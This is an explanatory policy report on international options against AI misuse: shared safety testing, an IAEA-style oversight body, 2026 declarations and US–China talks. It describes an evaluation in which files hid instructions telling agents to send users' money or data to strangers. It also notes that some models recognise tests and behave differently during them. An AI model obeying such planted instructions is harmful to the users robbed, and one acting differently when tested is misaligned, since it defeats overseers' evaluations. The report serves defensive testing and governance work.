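Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same proposal, says its author has become more hesitant since first writing it, because it now seems less likely that AI will improve itself explosively through software alone and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the alignment problem. Slower improvement would weaken the general case for a monopoly, because society would have more time to adapt. Even if companies solved alignment, however, people could still misuse AGI.

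Political support is also uncertain. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if US leaders come to expect explosive progress, but it considers them more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. To persuade the United States to join, allies could offer money, researchers and first claim on advanced chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it went ahead alone. Forethought admits many of these demands seem unlikely at present, but it wants governments to have a detailed design ready in case an event suddenly changes their minds.

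## Sharing safety research and testing across borders

States can also share research on preventing harm and methods for testing what models can do, while each continues to build, own and control its own AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes two degrees of cooperation. In coordination, governments agree on a goal and pursue it separately, as 27 countries and the EU did when their ministers signed a statement on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. In collaboration, they do the work together, as the British and American AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model.

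Unlike a joint project, sharing safety research and testing does not reduce the number of organisations that hold dangerous models. It reduces misuse only if someone acts on the findings, for instance if a developer adopts a better filter or restricts a model that showed dangerous capabilities in testing.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from competing countries and companies to agree on priorities for safety research. It held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the agreement does not bind any company or government.

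The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its main priorities on misuse are:

- Cyberattacks: harder tests of offensive ability, tools that help defenders patch software faster, and ways to detect campaigns that many AI agents carry out together.
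- Biological and chemical weapons: "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people compared with working without it (the trial by Hong and colleagues was one), agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- Sexual abuse images: filters for training data and tools for detection. The science here is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to use it.
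- Open-weight models: tests of how dangerous a model becomes if someone deliberately retrains it to do harm, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge so that retraining cannot easily restore it.

Open-weight models deserve the attention they get because Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard for users to remove after release. This method is worth sharing with a rival because people everywhere can download the rival's open-weight models.

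### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have gone beyond agreeing on research and have run tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the Network's work shows what friendly governments can do together but not whether rivals could do the same. Members also have their own agendas. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI centre will keep advocating for American interests in the Network.

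In the first joint test, a pilot in 2024, the institutes ran one model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compared how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in February 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which matters for misuse because a criminal can easily get around a safeguard that works only in English.

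The third test was the largest and examined AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks on their own. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member of the Network except the United States, although the testers used American software for part of the work.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two agents simulated tools and set them tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. Native speakers checked the translations and judged what the agents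 did.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The larger model passed about 57% in its best language and the smaller one about 35%. In the earlier test, which used only conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The models and topics differed between the two tests, so the drop only hints that safeguards work less well when a model can act. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task, so the 60% failure rate in English doesn't measure how often they committed fraud.

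Two other AI models judged the same behaviour and disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases. The AI judges were more lenient in most languages. If two institutes tested the same model, the one that used AI judges would therefore tend to report it as safer than the one that used human judges.

In the part on cyberattacks, teams from the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia studied how testers' choices change the result. They ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79. They started from the same settings, and then each team varied different ones. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Letting a model process 5 million tokens of text on each attempt, instead of 2.5 million, produced almost no extra successes. More randomness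 in the output hurt one model's performance, although Seah and colleagues and UK AISI disagree about which one.

The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults are a serious problem in testing for misuse, because a tester might conclude that a model cannot help a hacker when the test itself was broken. Catching these errors is probably the best reason for institutes to check each other's work.

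In July 2026 the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance, which is written for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Network's ten members have testing institutes. Most countries, however, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* attributes this finding to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from 37 countries and serve independently of governments and companies. Countries without this expertise have to rely on a developer or a foreign institute to tell them whether a model would help criminals.

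The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel found that criminals had used AI to assist cyberattacks and that novices might be able to use it for fraud and disinformation, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

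These findings add little to the existing evidence. Their main value is political, because all 193 UN member states received them from a body that no single country controls. The panel also isn't a fully independent check on earlier work, because Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, led the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. The panel has no power to regulate. It plans a fuller report for 2027.

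### Why rivals might cooperate

Rival countries may have reason to share safety research. Criminals can use a model built in one country to attack people in another, so each country gains if the other's models are harder to misuse. Some safety knowledge also gives a competitor little advantage in building more powerful AI. If both points are right, sharing that knowledge can benefit both countries, even if they distrust each other. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

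American and Chinese scientists already cooperate on AI safety research, much more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 shows how rival governments can share research and testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For years the United States would not ratify it, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to measure an explosion. Each could estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, but the waves travelled more efficiently through the rock at the main Soviet site than through the rock in Nevada. A formula that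 fitted American tests therefore made Soviet ones look too big.

Small errors of this kind lead to large errors in the estimated yield, because seismic magnitude rises with the logarithm of the explosive yield. If magnitude goes up by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the difference in rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal test of 250 kilotons.

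To settle the matter, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and worked out the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Scientists could compare this figure with the seismic readings. The two governments signed new rules for verification in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

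Both countries could check compliance with the treaty without revealing how their warheads worked. An AI equivalent would let a rival confirm how a model performed without learning how to build it.

The experiment is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, though. Washington and Moscow had agreed on the limit 14 years earlier, and their relations were improving quickly by 1988. Governments have no comparable limit for AI. The experiment measured yield, a single physical quantity that measurement does not change. But a model's ability to help make a biological weapon depends on who is using it and with what equipment, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

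### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways that cooperation could backfire: it might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage. They consider these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A risk of sharing it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a rival plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
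| Protocols | Common rules for reporting incidents | States push standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | A rival uses the computers for harmful work or tampers with the software | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | A rival learns how to get more out of its own models | Harder |

They think rivals could still cooperate safely on some work in the harder areas, such as evaluations of whether a model gives false or biased answers. But those tests reveal little about catastrophic misuse, and the tests that would reveal the most about it are the riskiest to share.

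Sharing a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons can be dangerous. A model may refuse or answer badly when simply asked for help making a virus, even if a determined expert could get more from it, so the tester tries different prompts, adds tools and perhaps removes the safeguards. If this works, the full record is both evidence that the model is dangerous and a set of instructions for getting dangerous help from it. The questions and answers may also describe how to make a weapon. A state that wanted such a model could use a scored test to measure its progress.

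ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends publishing how testers built and validated such a dataset but not its contents. Vetted governments could see more, and developers could see the weaknesses they need to fix. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, likewise separates what should be public, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay internal. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from the rest of the Network and decide case by case whether to share others.

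Withholding details is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the test. Allies may accept the result on trust, but a rival might suspect that the tester exaggerated the danger to slow the rival down. A possible solution is a secure facility where the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the questions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues think such facilities are feasible but say that much of the engineering remains to be done.

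Sharing security methods with a rival can help it protect its model weights from criminals, which is good for everyone. But the same protection would keep foreign spies out of a military programme, and it might encourage a government to build a model it would otherwise have considered too easy to steal.

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing general standards, such as cryptographic methods and ways for outsiders to check that protection is adequate, while each developer keeps its own defences secret. This seems right, since a thief would benefit most from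 the details.

### Whether better measurement is what's missing

Critics can accept all of this and still object that developers often know how to prevent misuse but nobody makes them do it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues agree with much of this. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Sexual abuse images are the clearest case, because tools to prevent them exist and some companies do not use them. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that more than 40 sets of rules and guidelines already exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work.

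Governments cannot enforce a limit they cannot measure. Suppose two countries agreed to restrict any model that would score above 85% on a type of weapons question, and a model then answered 83 out of 100 correctly. ISED uses the same score to illustrate statistical uncertainty, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Because that interval includes 85%, both countries could claim that the result supported them. They would need to agree beforehand on the number of questions, how hard the tester should try to draw out the model's ability, and who bears the burden of proof.

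The test ban treaty supports the reply, since the United States ratified it only once the measurement problem had a solution. It also supports the critics, because the limit came first and gave both sides a reason to solve that problem. For biological weapons, where experts still disagree about how much models help, shared testing could change which rules are possible. It will help much less with fraud and abusive images, where the harm is already clear and developers could act now.

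## An international body to oversee AGI developers

States could have an international body oversee AGI developers and make them respond when shared tests show that a model would help criminals. The body would not build AGI itself. It would set common rules, inspect developers or their national regulators for compliance, and impose or request penalties for violations. Companies and governments would keep their own models, so just as many organisations would hold a dangerous system, but all of them would have to test models before release, guard the weights and check who their customers are.

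States already have treaties of this kind for other dangerous technologies. The usual model for overseeing AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its history shows how important inspections are.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and must let the IAEA verify this.

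Each of these states declares its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors check the accounts by weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. They try to detect a loss before the state could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", enough that a state might be able to make a weapon. If the plutonium is in a form that a state could use quickly, the IAEA aims to detect the loss within about a month.

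At first IAEA inspectors looked almost entirely at what states had declared. Iraq passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, which became known only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, but only in states that agree to it.

The IAEA has little power to punish anyone. Its board of 35 states can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. In 1992 inspectors found that samples from North Korea did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years. But other governments failed to stop North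 Korea from leaving the NPT in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006, more than 13 years after inspectors had detected the breach.

The overall record is better than this case suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections are part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the high cost of a weapons programme.

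### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield describes how a similar system could develop for AI. He mainly assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power. A frontier training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of today's chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Few could afford such a run, and it would be hard to hide. The rules would therefore apply to training runs above a set amount of computing power, which regulators would raise over time. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but regulators can know it before training starts, while they often can't tell what a model can do until afterwards.

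Belfield's four institutions would support one another:

- National regulation would do most of the daily work. Companies would tell their government about large training runs in advance and later might need its approval. They would protect their weights, report how they use their data centres and submit to independent tests, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed.
- An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that they work. Like the IAEA it would have two tasks, spreading the benefits of the technology and monitoring compliance. It could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, starting with joint tests and eventually trying out inspections of data centres.
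- A Secure Chips Agreement would supply the penalty. States without a regulatory system certified by the agency could not import the most advanced chips.
- A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could carry out frontier training runs. This would be a joint project, and the other three institutions do not depend on it.

The Secure Chips Agreement resembles the bargain in the NPT, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of item that the main nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

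The features of the IAEA carry over to AI unevenly.

| Nuclear inspections | Equivalent for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| States declare nuclear material and facilities | States declare chips, data centres and large training runs | Well, as long as frontier training needs huge data centres |
| Inspectors measure the material | Auditors check what the chips are doing and test the models | Partly, because counting chips does not show what they compute |
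| Stolen material leaves a gap in the accounts | A thief copies the weights and the original stays where it was | Badly |
| The Security Council can order sanctions | Chip-exporting states stop deliveries | Possibly better, because no single state has a formal veto |
| Recognised nuclear powers are exempt from compulsory full inspections | The United States and China would have to accept inspections | Not at all |

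The exemption for nuclear powers is the biggest difference. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and any inspections they accept are voluntary. The IAEA can still do its main job of stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But an AI agency that exempted the leading countries would miss nearly every frontier model. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Belfield also mentions, is a better precedent on this point. It inspects declared sites in all its member states, including the United States, Russia and China.

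Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient training methods or could spread training over many small sites. More efficient methods would undermine both his threshold and MAGIC's.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or one of its allies may have a veto.

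The negotiators left verification out partly because the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections on its territory. Western governments still agreed to the treaty because many of their officials thought biological weapons had little military value and considered a ban without inspections better than none. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

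From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats but would expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' commercial secrets. Other countries also had objections, but the American decision ended the talks.

The United States had a point that biological weapons work is hard to detect. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample can multiply into a large stock within days. Finding a laboratory clean tells an inspector little about what it contained last month. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, and every kilogram of enriched uranium should appear in the accounts.

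AI resembles both nuclear and biological technology. Training a frontier model is like enriching uranium because it takes an enormous plant and a great deal of power. A finished model is more like a bacterial culture because anyone who has the weights can copy them, and the same model can be used for legitimate or criminal purposes. An international body could therefore supervise training much more easily than use. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections could expose companies' trade secrets. The same objection applies to AI companies, whose model weights and training methods may be worth more than any drug company's secrets.

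### The argument for an oversight body

Supporters of an international body can argue that AGI misuse crosses borders, so a state's own rules cannot fully protect its people. Attackers will go wherever it is easiest to get help, so one lax state can undo the strictness of others. An international body could detect and penalize breaches of common rules, which would give states and companies a reason to comply. The argument also assumes that enough states would accept such a body to cover the developers that matter. If all of this is true, the body would make misuse less common.

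The claim that misuse crosses borders is plainly true, as Anthropic's cases from China and Russia show.

A lax state is also a real danger. Suppose that ten countries host equally capable models. Nine turn away 95% of the criminals who seek help, and the tenth turns away half. If criminals choose a country at random, 9.5% get help. If they all learn to go to the tenth, 50% get it, and the other nine countries can't lower that figure by becoming stricter. However, a lax state does this much damage only if its models are nearly as good as the best. At present such models come mainly from the United States and China, so an international body could do a lot with few members but very little without those two.

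The argument is much weaker on whether a body could enforce its rules and whether enough states would join.

#### Detecting breaches and making them costly

An oversight body would mostly check whether companies took precautions, such as testing a model before release or registering a data centre. Only the company running a model could notice a criminal's request to it. The body would also struggle to detect a government using its own model for repression, because that government could still follow every rule on testing and security. Even if the body found the abuse, it would be reporting the government to other states that might do the same.

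Whether inspectors could reliably detect a hidden training run is a technical question about chips and data centres. But even perfect detection wouldn't be enough. A rational state will obey only if the loss it expects from cheating exceeds the gain:

probability of detection × probability of punishment once detected × size of the penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a state would gain $10 billion by secretly skipping the safety rules, inspectors have an 80% chance of finding out, and the penalty is $50 billion. If punishment always follows detection, the expected loss is $40 billion and the state should comply. If other governments agree to punish only one time in ten, the expected loss falls to $4 billion. Perfect inspections would raise it only to $5 billion, which is still too little to deter the state. The same problem arose with North Korea, where inspectors detected violations but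 governments could not agree on a response that worked.

Belfield's plan to withhold chips would let exporting states agree on the penalty beforehand, but the two countries that matter most are hard to threaten in this way. The United States designs most of the best chips, although it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them. China already faces American restrictions on these chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump wants to sell China only older ones and would accept selling it none. Since China can't lose chips it doesn't have, they would work better as a reward for joining than as a punishment for cheating.

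An AI body would also have less time to act than the IAEA, whose one-month target makes sense because a state needs weeks to turn plutonium into a bomb. People can use stolen or published weights almost at once, so an AI body would have to act before release, as Belfield's regulators would by withholding approval.

An oversight body could probably enforce rules on large training runs and testing before release, provided its members had committed to automatic penalties. It would be much less able to limit the damage after a theft or a dangerous open-weight release.

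### What governments have agreed so far

In the autumn of 2026, governments held several sets of talks and published two declarations, but created no new legal duties for developers. Their actions provide a good deal of evidence about whether enough states would accept a body with real powers.

#### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories are leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

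The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

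The call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it does not create an agency or a testing regime or set any thresholds. The proposed institution also has no stated power to punish anyone, so even if states built it exactly as described, it would lack a power that an oversight body needs.

The countries missing from the list of signatories matter more than the list's length. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The Dutch prime minister's signature may be the most useful, because chipmakers depend on ASML, a Dutch company.

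#### The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly

Any UN institution would have weak foundations to build on. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where all UN members can discuss the subject, but the discussions don't oblige anyone to act. The next meeting after Geneva in July 2026 is due in New York in 2027.

The UN General Assembly is due to discuss AI again on 15 December 2026. It can recommend that states create an oversight body and can start negotiations, but its resolutions generally do not bind members. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States and China each have a veto. A treaty is therefore the realistic way to create an AI equivalent of the IAEA, though it would bind only the states that ratify it.

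#### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on every list of signatories, but the countries listed differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those three countries may have signed later, since the declaration stayed open for signatures and their leaders attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

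The developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a shared public repository, using a common format. The governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses a border.

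Several of these promises would help against misuse. A shutdown mechanism could end an attack that depends on a company's own servers, and common reporting would warn other countries about a new method of attack. But the promises are loosely worded. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them argue that a particular test is neither. The signatories agree only to explore whether an international mechanism for cooperation would help. They promise to meet only the safety standards of national authorities, so a company in a country without such standards has little to comply with.

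Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced. For now, the main consequence of breaking them would be embarrassment, which may matter to a company that markets itself as responsible.

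#### The talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry still calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other.

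A channel between the US and China could still be valuable. If criminals or runaway agents in one country attacked a power grid in the other, the victim might mistake it for an act of war. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, similarly reduced the danger of misunderstanding. The AI channel does not limit either country's models, just as the hotline did not limit weapons.

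Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement could restrain one kind of use by states, but it does not address criminals' use of AI, and neither government has explained how the other could verify compliance.

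The two governments are now discussing many of the right subjects. Before the meeting, Bessent expected them to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. An oversight body would require much more than that. Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The American and Chinese positions

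Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China win the AI race.

Trump's government prefers voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

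The case for this approach is reasonable. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, including Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. Companies can start work at once, while a treaty would take years. They can also change their safeguards quickly when criminals find a way round them. If the United States accepted strict inspections while China cheated, it would lose its lead to a less careful country.

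The accord is weak because it lets each company decide how much safety work to do while under pressure from competitors. A company that spends an extra three months testing for biological weapons risk may lose customers to one that does not. Binding rules would impose the delay on both, so even a company that wants to be careful might prefer them. The accord also does not cover developers outside the United States.

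China's leaders talk more warmly about international cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a strong emphasis on helping other countries develop and use AI. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for joint efforts against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China has refused to slow its AI development, and nothing it has agreed to with Washington would require a slowdown.

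China's refusal is understandable, because a common limit on training would preserve the American lead, which the United States is trying to widen. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. China may also suspect that inspectors would collect intelligence for its rivals. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

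Rivalry between the United States and China does not make an agreement impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while competing fiercely, usually once both thought an unlimited race was worse than a limited one. American and Chinese leaders do not appear to think that about AI yet. They could more easily agree on narrow rules that do not affect who leads, such as common tests of whether AI models can help someone build biological weapons, since neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

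### Whether a central body could know enough

Some critics doubt that any central body could regulate AI well, even if every state joined. Their reasoning resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central planning. He argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is spread among millions of people, that much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances, and that no central office can collect it in time. In AI, developers know how they trained a model, users discover what it can do, and security staff see how criminals abuse it. Much of this knowledge changes from month to month. A central body's officials would learn of it late and might then need a hundred governments to agree before changing a rule.

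A global body could also spread its mistakes to every country. When one country chooses a bad threshold, others can see the result and do better, but they lose that comparison if all countries adopt the same one. For example, a threshold based on computing power could burden large harmless models while missing small dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against an agency that writes detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against an agency that makes developers prove their models are safe enough. Belfield suggests that before a large training run, companies could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. The developer would supply the knowledge, and the regulator would only have to judge it. That would still take experts, whom AI companies can pay far more than an international agency could.

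The objection is also weaker for some kinds of misuse than for others. Fraud varies from country to country and changes constantly, so a bank or a national police force will usually understand it better than a global agency. The standards for protecting model weights from theft differ much less between countries, and a pathogen made in one country can infect people in all of them. An international body would do best to limit itself to a few dangers like these and leave the rest to national authorities.

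### Middle powers and access to their markets

States that cannot persuade the United States and China to join a treaty could still influence American and Chinese companies. Under one proposal, middle powers such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU countries would require developers to let an approved evaluator test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before selling it in any of their markets. If the model failed, the company could not sell it in any of these countries until it had fixed the problem.

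The countries would need to act together. For example, a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion might face tests and resulting delays that cost it $1 billion a year. A country that provides 1% of its revenue, or $500 million, could not force it to comply, because leaving that market would be cheaper, but a group of countries that provides 30%, or $15 billion, probably could. Once the company has made a model safer for those customers, it may find it simplest to sell the same version everywhere.

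The EU already partly fills this role. Its AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put models on the European market, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. The company in the example could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

Acting through markets also addresses a criticism of the September call. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, including those against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. His proposal is faster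 than a new treaty, though it works best when prosecutors can prove that a company has broken a law. Market access rules could also apply before any harm occurs.

Companies also have some power, because they can withhold their models, as Meta did with one model in the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty there. If the best models became essential to business and defence, a country that kept them out would hurt itself more each year. The US government might also retaliate against countries that obstruct its companies, by imposing tariffs or refusing to share advanced models. The middle powers would therefore have the most influence if they began before they became dependent on foreign models, and if their tests were quick and clearly related to serious harm.

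Market access rules would also leave large gaps. They would not cover a model that a company uses only internally or that a government builds for its own army and police. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and people in the middle powers could still download it from elsewhere. The rules would work best on commercial models that run on a company's own servers, where the company can also see who is using them.

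## Continuous monitoring of models and their users

Companies can continuously monitor the models on their servers, both internally and after release, by looking at what users ask for and what the models do in response.

Monitoring reduces misuse only if abuse leaves traces that the provider can see, reviewers can tell it from ordinary use, and the provider acts before most of the damage is done. It also achieves little if the attacker can switch to an equally good model that nobody monitors.

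### Why a test before release is not enough

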